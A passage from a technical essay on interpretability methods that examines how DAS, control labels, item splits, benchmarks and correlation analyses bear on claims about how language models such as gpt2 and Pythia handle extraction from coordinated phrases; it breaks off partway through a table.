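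DAS scored highest by a wide margin. In the largest model it scored 9.95, which means it multiplied the odds in favour of the source's continuation by about 21,000. The probe scored 3.42 and difference in means 2.91. The two unsupervised methods scored about 1.8, linear discriminant analysis 0.27 and a random direction 0.01.

A random direction has almost no effect, so the effect of DAS cannot come simply from disturbing the model. But this doesn't show that the model uses the direction DAS finds, because the search may have combined a real difference between the inputs with an unrelated way of changing the output.

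### Control labels with arbitrary words

To estimate how much the search contributes, Arora and colleagues adapted an idea from research on probes, where a control task asks whether a probe can learn labels that have nothing to do with the property under study. Their version works as follows:

1. Take a task with two classes of input, such as sentences that should continue with "he" and sentences that should continue with "she".
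2. Replace "he" with "dog" and "she" with "give" throughout. Every sentence stays in its original class.
3. Run the search again, so that it now looks for a direction that makes the model predict "give" where it had been asked for "dog", and vice versa.
4. Compute ODDS with the new words, and subtract it from the original ODDS at the same layer and token.

No sensible mechanism connects a masculine subject to "dog", so a high control score shows how well the search can link a difference between the inputs to an arbitrary output. Selectivity is the task score minus the control score. The table gives the scores before and after this subtraction for four of the nine models.

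| Pythia model | DAS, before | Probe, before | Difference in means, before | DAS, after | Probe, after | Difference in means, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 410M | 10.24 | 3.69 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 3.33 |
| 1B | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.17 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 6.9B | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.91 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

Subtracting the control removes most of DAS's advantage. DAS stays slightly ahead in the three smallest models, but the probe scores higher than DAS in models with 160 million parameters or more, and difference in means also does so in the three largest. The probe's score rises after subtraction because some of its control scores are negative.

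Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from using the model's outputs during training. A probe is trained only on class labels, so renaming the classes leaves its direction essentially unchanged. There is little reason to expect that direction to make the model favour "give" over "dog". DAS can search for a new direction that does.

The earlier example reproduces this pattern if we add a third dimension that controls the choice between "dog" and "give" and assume that the two classes don't differ along it. DAS then finds a new direction for each set of labels, while difference in means always uses the direction of v.

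| Method | Original labels | Arbitrary words | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Difference in means | 5 | 0 | −5 |

Subtracting the control effect, measured with arbitrary words, reduces the DAS score from 9 to 2.5 but leaves the difference-in-means score at 5. A low selectivity for DAS therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks a mechanism. The two classes still differ by 5 along the direction that controls the original output, and the control subtracts part of that difference from the DAS score too.

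The result also depends on which words the control uses. If the odds between "dog" and "give" responded only half as strongly to movement along the third dimension, the control score would be 3.25 and the remainder would be 5.75, which is more than the effect of copying the whole activation. An arbitrary pair of words can therefore make the control score too high or too low, depending on how easily the intervention shifts the model's odds between them.

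The DAS results are still partly informative after the control is taken into account. Arora and colleagues found that DAS and probes largely identify the same tokens as most important at each layer, although the sizes of the effects differ. The location of an effect may therefore be more trustworthy than its size.

### Control labels that are flipped

In their main experiment, Boguraev and Mahowald search for a direction that makes a full stop more likely after an unextractable phrase such as "baked cookies and won". For the control, they keep the original words as labels but swap them, then train another intervention on the same pairs. This rewards a direction for making "the" more likely when it copies the position of "looked down and saw".

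They then subtract the control's ODDS from the original's and average the difference over the five seeds. For gpt2, the average is 5.03 for the layer 6 block output at "and", the site they examine in most detail.

Averaging over seeds is stricter than reporting the best of three, which Wu and colleagues did because a poor run may have got stuck. The average shows how reliably the search finds an effect, but averaging won't correct the result if every run relies on the same irrelevant difference between the classes.

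An advantage of flipping the labels over using arbitrary words is that both searches have the same pairs and the same two continuations, so the control can't be harder merely because its words are harder to produce. In the linear example, the control score is (|v| − v·g)/2, or 4, and the difference between the two searches' scores is v·g, or 5, which is exactly the effect of copying the whole activation. The length of v, which reflects every difference between the classes, cancels out.

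The gender example shows the same thing. A direction halfway between gender and plural makes the verb plural when the source is feminine, and a direction halfway between gender and singular makes it singular to the same degree. The original and control scores are equal, so their difference is zero.

This cancellation is exact only if the model responds equally in both directions. Suppose the classes differ by 12 units along an inert dimension and not at all along the steering direction, and that movement toward a full stop changes the log odds by 1 per unit but movement toward "the" changes them by only 0.5. The original search then scores 6 and the control 3, a difference of 3 even though the model doesn't use the inert dimension. Something similar could happen with coordinated phrases, because "the" is already the label of the unextractable base, so pushing the model further toward it may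 have less effect.

Neither kind of control accounts for a real difference between the classes that affects the output for reasons unrelated to extraction. The classifier trained on word vectors showed that the first verb phrases of extractable conjuncts differ systematically from those of unextractable ones. If gpt2 assigns a higher probability to an early end of any sentence whose first verb has no object, a direction that encodes this tendency would score well with the correct labels and badly with the flipped ones. Its score would therefore remain after subtracting the control score, even though the direction had nothing to do with extraction.

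The controls therefore estimate how much of an effect exceeds what the same search could achieve with labels the model is not expected to use. They do not show whether a mechanism is faithful. Researchers have to vary the items to find out which difference between the classes produced this excess.

### The theorem about unrestricted maps

DAS can only rotate an activation before copying part of it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* examines what happens without this limit. Its intervention applies a reversible function, called an alignment map, to the base and source activations. It then copies some of the resulting numbers from source to base and reverses the map to obtain an ordinary activation.

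The theorem concerns any network and any algorithm for its task that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables, with at least one left over in each layer.
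- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, some alignment map makes every interchange give the output the algorithm predicts, even if the network never used that algorithm.

The proof works because a sufficiently complicated map can compute the algorithm's variable itself. Each input has its own activation, so the map can identify the input from the activation, look up the value the variable should have, and store that value in one number. It stores the information about the rest of the input in the other numbers. When an interchange replaces the stored value, the map's inverse returns an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, which the third assumption guarantees is possible.

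The paper proves that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption that different inputs produce different activations, if numerical rounding is ignored. The third assumption can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce nearly every output in practice.

### Random models and complicated maps

The theorem proves that a suitable map exists but doesn't prove that gradient descent can find one. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* tests whether it can, using reversible neural networks as alignment maps. When the task was to judge whether two pairs have the same relation, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80 per cent in a small network with random weights.

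The language model experiments used sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names repeat in the same or reverse order. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learn the task during training, but the alignment maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent in randomly initialised models of all four sizes. The untrained models don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and in that respect the result is stronger than the theorem would suggest.

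The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA before and after that point, but the linear map's IIA rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training.

In another experiment, researchers trained two small networks to compute the same logical function with different algorithms, just as 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 and 2 × (3 + 5) reach the same result by different steps. Linear maps reached a perfect IIA for the algorithm each network had been trained to use, but only about 0.75 and 0.65 for the alternatives. Non-linear maps reached nearly perfect scores for both algorithms in both networks, so the score could no longer be used to tell which algorithm a network was using.

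Even a complicated map failed on one algorithm for the task with pairs, which required it to isolate the exact value of the first object. With 1.28 million training examples, its IIA never rose above 0.55, even on those examples. With only 1,000, it passed 0.99 on the training set, which suggests the map could memorise a small set of cases but couldn't learn the general function that the proof describes.

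### What this means for a single direction

The theorem doesn't apply to the direction that Boguraev and Mahowald look for, because a one-dimensional projection can't look up inputs in a table. In the Pythia experiments, the maps copied half of the model's dimensions after two passes through a million interventions, whereas Boguraev and Mahowald's search copies one dimension after a single pass through 400 pairs. The experiments with known algorithms also give some reason to trust linear maps, which identified the right algorithm when non-linear maps could not.

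But linearity alone doesn't make a map safe. DAS has an effect in untrained models even with one direction, and Sutter and colleagues found parasite features in trained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers. They used linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, so their experiments don't show how often ordinary DAS finds such features, though their theoretical argument also covers rotations.

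The number of distinct items also matters. Each of Boguraev and Mahowald's searches trains on twelve conjuncts, six from each class, and the 400 pairs come from varying the words around them. An activation from one of gpt2's blocks has 768 dimensions, and in a space that large, some direction will separate twelve phrases into almost any two groups, even groups chosen at random. If the search can connect that direction to one that controls full stops, it can produce an effect on the training items without finding anything that extractable phrases have in common.

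### Generalisation as a constraint

An experiment with names in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* suggests how to detect this. In the main experiments, the training and test sets shared names but no sentences. The researchers then repeated the experiment with no shared names. Even the complex map now failed in the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model, but in the trained model it remained perfect and the linear map still had a reasonably high IIA.

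The map for the random model had apparently learned facts about particular names. These facts carried over to new sentences with the same names, so the map scored perfectly on an ordinary test set, but they didn't help with names absent from its training data. The trained model treats names alike for this task, so a map that works for some names can work for others. The paper concludes that generalisation should play a crucial part in this kind of analysis, since the theorem guarantees only that a map exists and allows extreme overfitting.

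In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues connect the difficulty to an older one in philosophy. On early accounts, a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping matches the system's states to the computation's. Critics argued that this made the idea trivial, because almost any computation could be found in almost any system if the mapping was permissive enough. One response was to require the mapping to respect causes and effects, but the theorem shows that the problem returns if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. The paper's emphasis on how a system generalises is relevant both to which mappings to allow and to what counts as representation.

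Sutter and colleagues also call for more attention to robustness and generalisation, but their example shows why testing on new items may not be enough. Such tests can expose a direction that works only on its training items, but not one that relies on a difference also present in the new items. In the example, the neuron that records gender does so for every subject, not only for "man" and "woman". A direction that combines it with the control for plural verbs would therefore work just as well on "king" and "queen", which the search had never seen.

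## Generalisation to unseen items

A test on new items shows little unless researchers say how those items differ from the training items. For example, a test sentence with a coordinated phrase can differ in its opening words, its conjunct, its degree of acceptability, or the kind of text it comes from.

### Degrees of novelty

| What is new | Example | What success rules out | What could still explain success |
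|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence around a trained conjunct | "We heard what he looked down and saw", after training on "I know what she looked down and saw" | Reliance on particular sentences | Reliance on particular conjuncts |
| A conjunct from a trained class | "sat back and enjoyed", after training on other acceptable conjuncts | Reliance on particular conjuncts | Any property the whole class shares |
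| The degree of acceptability | A conjunct that people rate near the middle of the scale | Reliance on features found only in the clearest cases | A property that rises and falls with acceptability |
| The kind of text | "we offer you meat and bread", from an old book | A direction that has a consistent meaning only in the test sentences | A property common in ordinary text but irrelevant to extraction |

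A sentence-level split keeps every conjunct in both the training and test sets and changes only the surrounding words, while an item-level split keeps some conjuncts out of training. The choice of split can determine the result. In an untrained Pythia model, complex alignment maps succeeded on new sentences but failed when the names were also new.

A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, it could work for a new conjunct in a familiar sentence frame but fail for a familiar conjunct in a new frame. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) draws a related formal distinction between abstractions that hold in one environment, in a limited set of environments, and in all environments.

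Unrelated text is a special case because researchers can interpret the results but have no correct answers to score them against. For example, nobody knows in advance where "meat and bread" should lie on a direction for extraction.

### The blocking experiment

Boguraev and Mahowald chose sixteen training conjuncts on which people and models broadly agreed, eight highly acceptable in questions and eight highly unacceptable. They also matched the conjuncts' token lengths, so that an intervention at "and", for instance, acts on the same position in both sentences.

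For each of the five seeds, they randomly divide the conjuncts into six for training and two for testing. They don't say that they divide each class separately, but they almost certainly do, because each class has eight conjuncts and a single division of all sixteen would leave eight unused. Each seed therefore has twelve training conjuncts and four test conjuncts. From these they generate 400 training pairs and 100 test pairs by varying the opening words and the subject.

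Suppose one seed holds out "sat back and enjoyed" and "cooked dinner and read". The researchers learn a direction from the other conjuncts and use it to copy the position at "and" from "I know what she sat back and enjoyed" to "I know what she cooked dinner and read". They then measure how far the odds after "read" move from "the" toward a full stop.

The unextractable sentence is the base in every test pair, as in training. The test therefore shows whether the direction can create an expectation of a gap where the model had little, but not whether it can remove one, which a mechanism that controls extraction should also do.

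The researchers ran the experiment on gpt2, pythia-410m-deduped and Qwen2-0.5b, at the block output, the attention heads and the MLP. They expected the strongest effects at the second verb, where it becomes clear whether the phrase allows extraction. In the Pythia and Qwen models, the effects on held-out conjuncts were weak until the final position, as expected. In gpt2, the effects were strong at every position from the words after the first verb ("down" or "cookies") to the second verb, and there was some effect at the first verb.

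The control-adjusted average of 5.03 for gpt2's layer 6 block output at "and" comes from these held-out pairs and corresponds to a factor of about 150 in the odds. This average may be slightly too high, because Boguraev and Mahowald picked the site for closer study partly because its effect was large. Their training times imply about 300 runs per seed for gpt2, half of them controls, so they had roughly 150 combinations of layer, component and position to choose from. The highest of 150 noisy scores will usually be somewhat higher than the same site would score on new conjuncts.

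The early effects in gpt2 also limit what the test can show. These models read from left to right, so the activation at "and" can't contain information about whether "saw" or "won" comes next, or about how the second event relates to the first. A direction at "and" can therefore separate the two classes only by what the first verb phrase reveals. Boguraev and Mahowald reach the same view after seeing the results, suggesting that gpt2 relies heavily on the first verb phrase and that first verbs in extractable conjuncts tend to be less transitive and to have lighter meanings.

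They compare this with evidence that people use a verb to anticipate what a speaker will mention next, and propose eye-tracking experiments to test whether the first verb phrase similarly influences human readers of these questions. The explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result, so the same experiment can't confirm it.

### Many sentences from few conjuncts

Each seed's hundred test pairs contain only two extractable and two unextractable conjuncts. These can combine in four ways, so an even sample has about 25 pairs of each combination. Changing "I know" to "I saw" produces a new sentence but little new evidence about "sat back and enjoyed".

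Statisticians estimate the cost of such repetition with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of pairs, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative. With n = 100, m = 25 and ρ = 0.8, the denominator is 1 + 24 × 0.8 = 20.2, and the 100 pairs are worth about 5. If ρ were only 0.1, they would be worth about 29. The true correlation is unknown, but it is probably high if the intervention works in much the same way whatever the subject of the sentence. Even the lower figure of 5 is generous, because the four combinations share conjuncts.

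Reshuffling the conjuncts for every seed lets the experiment test more of them. Each conjunct has a one-in-four chance of being held out for a given seed, so it has a 76 per cent chance (1 − 0.75⁵) of being tested at least once over five seeds. On average, the experiment tests about six of the eight conjuncts in each class. Reshuffling also makes a lucky split less likely to determine the result. A direction that relied only on the training conjuncts and placed each new one at random would put all four held-out conjuncts on the correct side with probability 1 in 16, but would rarely do so for several seeds.

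However, some held-out conjuncts aren't entirely new. "Woke up" occurs in both "woke up and smelled" and "woke up and thought of". Of the 28 ways to hold out two of the eight extractable conjuncts, 12 put one "woke up" conjunct in the test set and leave the other in training, so this should happen in about two of the five seeds. In those seeds, when the opening words also match, as in "I know what she woke up and", the activations up to "and" are exactly the same in training and testing. At the layer 6 site that Boguraev and Mahowald study most closely, one of the two held-out extractable conjuncts is then identical to a training item.

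The other repeated verbs matter less at "and" because they come later in the sentence. "Got" occurs in two extractable conjuncts and "enrolled in" in two unextractable ones, always as the second verb. These repeated verbs could still make the test easier at the final position, where all three models show an effect.

A grouped split would avoid both problems by keeping conjuncts that share a verb on the same side. Researchers could also hold out one conjunct from each class at a time. There are 64 such combinations, and at five seconds per run, training on every combination at one gpt2 site would take less than six minutes. Reporting the result for each conjunct would show whether the direction works for nearly all of them or very well for a few.

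### Clear cases make the test easier

Training on conjuncts that people and models agree about makes sense because the labels are reliable, but testing on similarly clear conjuncts is less demanding. The lowest human rating among the eight acceptable conjuncts is 5.00 and the highest among the unacceptable ones is 2.76, so the held-out test includes no conjuncts rated between these values.

Suppose a direction measures extractability with random error whose standard deviation is 1, and researchers sort conjuncts by whether they lie above or below the midpoint between the classes. If the classes are 4 units apart, 2 per cent of the conjuncts will fall on the wrong side. If the classes are 1 unit apart, 31 per cent will, and the same direction will look mediocre rather than almost perfect.

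The requirement that people and models agree also leaves few conjuncts that people accept and a model rejects. These are the best evidence for distinguishing a direction the model uses from one that tracks some property important to people, because the first should follow the model's behaviour on them and the second might not.

The other 17 of the 33 conjuncts, which include the intermediate cases, are not used in training. Boguraev and Mahowald measure their positions along the direction but don't report separate interventions on the intermediate ones. They could run the same interchange with an intermediate conjunct as the source. If the direction controls extraction by degrees, the effect should be smaller than with "looked down and saw" and larger than with another unextractable conjunct.

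### A cue that both sets share

New conjuncts don't help if they contain the same cue as the old ones. Among the sixteen conjuncts, every acceptable one begins with a verb that has no object ("looked", "went", "woke", "came", "ran", "drove" or "sat"), while every unacceptable one begins with a verb and its object, as in "picked strawberries", "ate candy" and "called his boyfriend". However the researchers shuffle these conjuncts, a direction that encodes whether the first verb has an object will separate the held-out ones perfectly.

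The GloVe classifier's results show how much information of this kind is available without any understanding of the sentence. From the first verb, it classified 12 of the 16 conjuncts correctly (75 per cent). This is only modest evidence, since random guessing would do at least as well about 4 per cent of the time. The perfect score from the whole first verb phrase is more worrying. The classifier averages the word vectors, so it ignores word order, yet it still separates phrases such as "looked down" from phrases such as "baked cookies".

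The two "woke up" conjuncts also make the classifier's task slightly easier, because when the researchers hold out one, the other stays in the training set with the same first verb phrase and label. This overlap can't explain why the classifier labels the other fourteen correctly.

The classifier shows that a cue exists, but it doesn't show that gpt2 uses it. If gpt2 uses the cue to predict full stops, a direction that records the cue will succeed on the held-out conjuncts as well as on the training ones.

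### Splits that separate the cue from the mechanism

Holding out all transitive first verbs would not separate transitivity from extraction in the sixteen existing conjuncts, because it would remove the entire unextractable class. Researchers first need conjuncts in which transitivity and unextractability do not coincide.

"Opened the drawer and found" could serve as an extractable conjunct whose first verb has an object, since "I know what she opened the drawer and found" sounds fairly natural. "Slept badly and painted" could serve as an unextractable conjunct whose first verb has no object. Both would need human ratings and wh-licensing scores before use. Fergus and Goldberg's 96-item follow-up controlled for whether the first verb had an object, so it may be a good source of further examples.

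For example, a conjunct's position along a direction might go up by 0.3 if it allows extraction and by 0.7 if its first verb has no object.

| Source | Base | Source position | Base position | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | baked cookies and won | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| opened the drawer and found | baked cookies and won | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| looked down and saw | slept badly and painted | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
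| opened the drawer and found | slept badly and painted | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.4 |

The existing experiment contains only pairs like the one in the first row, where the direction works as well as one that responds to extraction alone. In the middle rows, where both conjuncts have the same kind of first verb, the effect falls to less than a third. In the last row, extraction and the kind of first verb conflict, and the intervention moves the model the wrong way. A direction that responded only to extraction would give the same difference in all four rows.

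Researchers could also restrict the training set to conjuncts whose first verbs have no object, with both extractable and unextractable examples, and test on conjuncts whose first verbs do have one. None of the first verbs in training would have an object, so the presence of an object couldn't help the search separate the classes. Success in the test would show that the direction encodes something that applies to both kinds of verb.

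The correct answer in these tests depends on the model's own behaviour. If gpt2 assigns low probability to a gap after "opened the drawer and found", even though people accept the question, a faithful direction should group the phrase with the unextractable conjuncts. A poor result on crossed items would then be evidence against the hypothesis that gpt2 tracks event structure, but not against the direction.

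The existing data contain one small test of a related cue. Most of the unextractable conjuncts have an ordinary noun immediately before "and", such as "cookies" or "candy", while most of the extractable ones have a short adverb, such as "down", "out" or "back". However, "drove to the market and bought" is extractable even though a noun comes before "and". If the direction mainly records the word before "and", this conjunct should lie closer to the unextractable ones than expected from people's ratings or the model's score. One conjunct can't settle the question, but checking its position would require no new experiment.

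Changing an irrelevant property is useful in other tasks too. Geiger and colleagues describe work in which researchers located the variables a model uses and then predicted whether it would succeed on variants of the task. For instance, a question about whether a price falls between two limits might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency doesn't affect the comparison, so a variable that really encodes the result of comparing the price with a limit should still do so when the currency changes.

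### An experiment with two names

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) tested how badly DAS overfits when it has few training items. They used gpt2 and sentences in which one of two names is repeated. For example, after "Then, Mary and John were working at the office. John decided to give a book to", the model should predict "Mary". They looked for a direction that records whether the repeated name came first or second at the beginning of the sentence.

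Their full dataset has 216 names, 144 objects and 75 places, split equally between training and testing. Two sentence templates appear in training and a third only in testing, so the test changes both the items and the template. To study overfitting, they made a much smaller training set with two names and one template. At every layer, they trained one direction in the residual stream and one in the MLP, and tested each on the full range of names and templates.

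They measured success by how much the intervention reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

reduction = 1 − (preference after intervention / preference before)

The preference is the natural logarithm of the odds of the correct name against the other. A typical value before intervention is 3.5, which means the correct name is 33 times as probable as the other. An intervention that lowers this to 1.75 reduces the preference by 50 per cent. A reduction of more than 100 per cent means the wrong name is now more probable.

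The researchers expected DAS to find a direction with a large effect in every layer, because two names and one template produce only a few distinct activations. Directions trained on two names did overfit somewhat, as their effect was significantly larger on their training sentences than on the full test set. But the effect was still largest in layer 8, which lies between the attention heads that detect the repetition and those that copy the correct name, and was high in neighbouring layers. In some other layers, training on the small dataset produced an effect above zero, but never a large one.

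So having few items inflated the size of the effect without making every layer look important. This is consistent with Arora and colleagues' finding that DAS and probes largely agree on which tokens matter, but not on how much. It offers some reassurance about the experiment with twelve conjuncts, at least about where the effect occurs. However, memorising words could help the search more in that experiment, because extractability depends on the words themselves, whereas the position of a repeated name is a yes/no property that doesn't depend on which names occur.

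A test on new names also can't detect every failure. Makelov and colleagues argue that the model doesn't ordinarily use the direction they found in the layer 8 MLP, even though overwriting it has a consistent effect.

### Splits by entity and by context in benchmarks

Benchmarks for interpretability methods can measure how much a method's performance drops on unseen items across thousands of examples. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one such benchmark, *RAVEL*, from facts that a language model can reproduce about entities, including 3,552 cities and 986 verbs. The aim is to find a subspace that carries one attribute of an entity, such as a city's continent, separately from the others. If researchers copy the continent subspace from "Tokyo" to "Paris", the model should place Paris in Asia but still give French as the language spoken there.

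The benchmark has two separate splits:

- The entity split uses half of the entities for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing, with the same prompts in each set.
- The context split divides the prompts in the same proportions and uses the same entities in each set.

Its main score averages how often an intervention changes the intended attribute to the source's value and how often it leaves the other attributes alone. An intervention with no effect would score about 50%, because it would never change the intended attribute and would always leave the others alone.

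| Method, tested on Llama2-7B | New entities | New contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1 | 65.6 |

Replacing the whole activation requires no training and scores nearly the same on the two splits, which suggests that neither split is inherently much harder. Ordinary DAS also scores about the same on both. The version trained to protect the other attributes has the best scores, but it beats ordinary DAS by 8.3 points in new contexts and only 3.6 for new entities. More than half of the improvement therefore seems to depend on the entities having appeared in training, which a context split alone would not have shown.

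The results also depend on the layer. In early layers, the features Huang and colleagues found failed to change the intended attribute for unseen entities. From layer 8 of the model's 32 layers, they changed it fairly reliably, and the best overall score came at layer 16, where they also affected the other attributes less. A likely explanation is that early activations mainly identify the words in a name such as "Tokyo", and the model retrieves facts about the city later. A search in early layers can find features that link the names of the training cities to Asia, but those features won't work for unseen cities. Researchers who train a direction at every layer therefore need to test it on unseen items at every layer.

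Mueller and colleagues' benchmark includes several kinds of novelty. Its version of the repeated-name task has a private test set with names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Participants submit their methods without seeing this set, so they can't tune the methods to its results or pick the best of many attempts. The arithmetic task uses all pairs of one-digit and two-digit numbers in six templates. Its held-out questions contain familiar numbers in new combinations, which is a weaker form of novelty.

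In the baseline results for the name task, DAS predicted the model's preferences with a mean squared error of 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for its identity. Copying the full outputs of attention heads gave errors of 2.45 and 2.82, so learning a direction modestly reduced the error.

For the continent, country and language of cities, DAS averaged 57 to 75 per cent across layers and reached 64 to 85 per cent in the best layer. Copying the whole activation averaged 45 to 53 per cent. Half the test cases require the answer to stay the same, so leaving the activation unchanged would again be correct about half the time.

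DAS can do well with a small training set. The benchmark's simple multiple-choice task has only 110 training examples, yet DAS averaged 94 to 95 per cent on the answer variable in the two larger models. Private tests with unseen names matter even more for the non-linear methods described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, because flexible maps can store facts about the training names.

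### Projecting unrelated text

To find out what their direction represents, Boguraev and Mahowald looked at text that has nothing to do with extraction. They concentrated on gpt2's layer 6 block output at "and" and proceeded as follows:

1. They divided the Gutenberg corpus, a collection of older English books, into chunks of eight tokens, the length of their test sentences.
2. They chose 100,000 chunks at random and ran gpt2 on each one separately.
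3. They projected the activation at the relevant token onto each of the five directions from the five seeds. In the chunks they print, this is the second-to-last token, where "and" stands in a sentence such as "I know what she looked down and saw".
4. They reversed the sign of a direction where necessary, so that high values always meant "extractable", and put the five sets of values on a common scale before averaging them.
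5. They removed chunks in which the relevant token was only white space, then listed the 75 highest and 75 lowest.

The two lists suggest two uses of "and". At the extractable end, "and" often joins actions that form one event, as in "he had crept up and stolen" and "men look up and see". At the other end, it often joins things of the same kind, as in "meat and bread" and "books and papers". Similarly, the extractable end includes "to" when it expresses a purpose, as in "we sat down to make", and the unextractable end includes "or", "nor" and the commas in lists.

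Boguraev and Mahowald therefore propose that gpt2 represents "and" differently when it relates one event to another and when it works as a purely logical connective. This resembles Andrew Kehler's 2002 classification, which allows extraction when the two verb phrases describe a natural sequence or a cause and its effect, but not when they are merely parallel. The result is a useful source of hypotheses because the training objective did not include purpose or sequence. The researchers describe the analysis as qualitative and noisy.

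The lists contain only 150 of the 100,000 chunks, so a pattern at the extremes may not hold for the other 99.85 per cent. Even the lists aren't uniform, since the extractable one includes four copyright notices of the form "© 30Aug50". Makelov and colleagues cite earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found that the top examples for a single neuron can suggest different meanings in different datasets. The same could happen with a direction if researchers replaced old books with news articles or conversations.

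Top examples can also mislead because they show readers text that the model hadn't yet processed. A reader of "we offer you meat and bread" knows that "and" joins two nouns, but gpt2's activation at "and" can depend only on "we offer you meat and". The direction may therefore record what the model predicts will come next, or simply what came before.

The training conjuncts differ in whether another noun could naturally follow "and". "Cakes" could follow "she baked cookies and", but a noun would be odd after "she looked down and". A direction that encoded whether the model expects another noun would separate the training classes and put "meat and" at the unextractable end. It would also explain why "walking back and forth", "went in and out" and "wanders to and fro" rank near the top of the extractable list. In these phrases "and" follows an adverb, as it does in "looked down and saw", but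 it doesn't join two events in sequence or connect a cause with an effect.

The direction could still be relevant to extraction under this alternative. If gpt2 predicts that the list of baked goods will continue, it may assign a lower probability to a second verb with a gap after it. But the direction would then encode a prediction about the next word instead of a distinction between two meanings of "and".

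A projection alone doesn't show that the direction affects how the model processes the new text. When Makelov and colleagues projected ordinary web text onto their direction for repeated names, they also removed the direction and recorded how the model's predictions and attention changed. Researchers could run a similar check on the Gutenberg chunks by copying the position along the direction from "he had crept up and" to "we offer you meat and", to see whether gpt2 becomes less likely to predict a noun and more likely to predict a verb. They could then repeat the test with phrases such as "she opened the door and", where "and" follows a noun but a second action is likely to come next.

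## Correlation between subspace position and graded behaviour

Every coordinated phrase has a wh-licensing score, so researchers can compare its position on a direction for extraction with the model's behaviour, even though nobody knows where a phrase such as "meat and bread" should lie. Boguraev and Mahowald correlate the positions with the scores and treat a high correlation as evidence that the direction is faithful. The strength of that evidence depends on which conjuncts produce the correlation and on how strongly positions on other directions would correlate with the scores.

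### From sentences to one number

For one layer, component and token position in a model, the calculation has five steps:

1. Train a direction on six extractable and six unextractable conjuncts.
2. Run the model on 100 sentences for each of the 33 conjuncts, and project the activation at the chosen token onto the direction.
3. Average the 100 positions, so that each conjunct has one.
4. Correlate the 33 average positions with the 33 mean wh-licensing scores, each of which comes from 400 minimal pairs.
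5. Take the absolute value of the correlation and average it over the five seeds.

The correlation is Pearson's r. If x is a conjunct's position, y is its score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all conjuncts, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation coefficient r ranges from −1 to 1, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Multiplying every position by ten leaves r unchanged. A direction along which the conjuncts barely differ can therefore have the same correlation as one along which they differ widely, although copying a position from one conjunct to another would change the activation far less along the first direction.

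For each seed, the 33 conjuncts consist of 12 used to train the direction, 4 clear cases held out from training, and 17 that are not used for training with any seed. The 17 include the intermediate cases, which matter most for the argument from graded behaviour.

### High correlations where the effects are weak

Boguraev and Mahowald plot the correlation for every layer and token position in gpt2, pythia-410m-deduped and Qwen2-0.5b, and describe it as high across positions. In gpt2 this matches the causal results, since interventions also have strong effects from the words after the first verb onward. In the other two models, interventions have only weak effects until the final position, even though the conjuncts' locations in the subspace already correlate with their wh-licensing scores at earlier tokens.

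The paper suggests that all three models begin to process extraction early in the phrase but rely on the early information to different degrees. For example, a model might form an estimate at "looked down" and revise it at "saw", with the first estimate having more influence in gpt2. Alternatively, the early information might be readable but unused. For instance, a direction could record whether the first verb has an object without the model using this to predict a gap.

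The model may use the information at a token even if overwriting it there has only a weak effect. The activations at "looked", "down" and "and" may all carry the same information, so later layers could still get it from the other two tokens. Researchers could test this by overwriting the subspace position at all three tokens in the same run. A large combined effect in Pythia would mean that the early information is used but redundant. If the effect stayed small, the high correlations at those tokens would have little to do with how Pythia predicts whether there will be a gap.

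The meaning of the correlation also changes along the phrase. At the first verb, r depends on how well that verb alone predicts the final score. For example, the two "woke up" conjuncts have practically the same average position as far as "and", although gpt2 scores them 5.76 and 6.35. A high correlation at the first verb means that the beginning of the phrase predicts the model's eventual behaviour well, but not that the model has already determined whether the phrase allows extraction.

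### How much of the correlation two classes supply

The sixteen clear conjuncts can produce a high correlation by themselves. In gpt2, the eight acceptable ones have an average wh-licensing score of 5.25 and the eight unacceptable ones 0.58. Suppose a direction encodes only the class, giving every acceptable conjunct a position of 1 and every unacceptable one a position of 0. Let d be half the distance between the two average scores, and w the average variance of the scores within a class. Then

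r² = d² / (d² + w)

For gpt2, d is 2.33 and w is 0.92, so r² = 5.45 / 6.37 = 0.856 and r is 0.93. The other two models give almost the same result.

| Model | Average score, acceptable | Average score, unacceptable | Variance within a class | r from class alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt2 | 5.25 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| pythia-410m-deduped | 5.27 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
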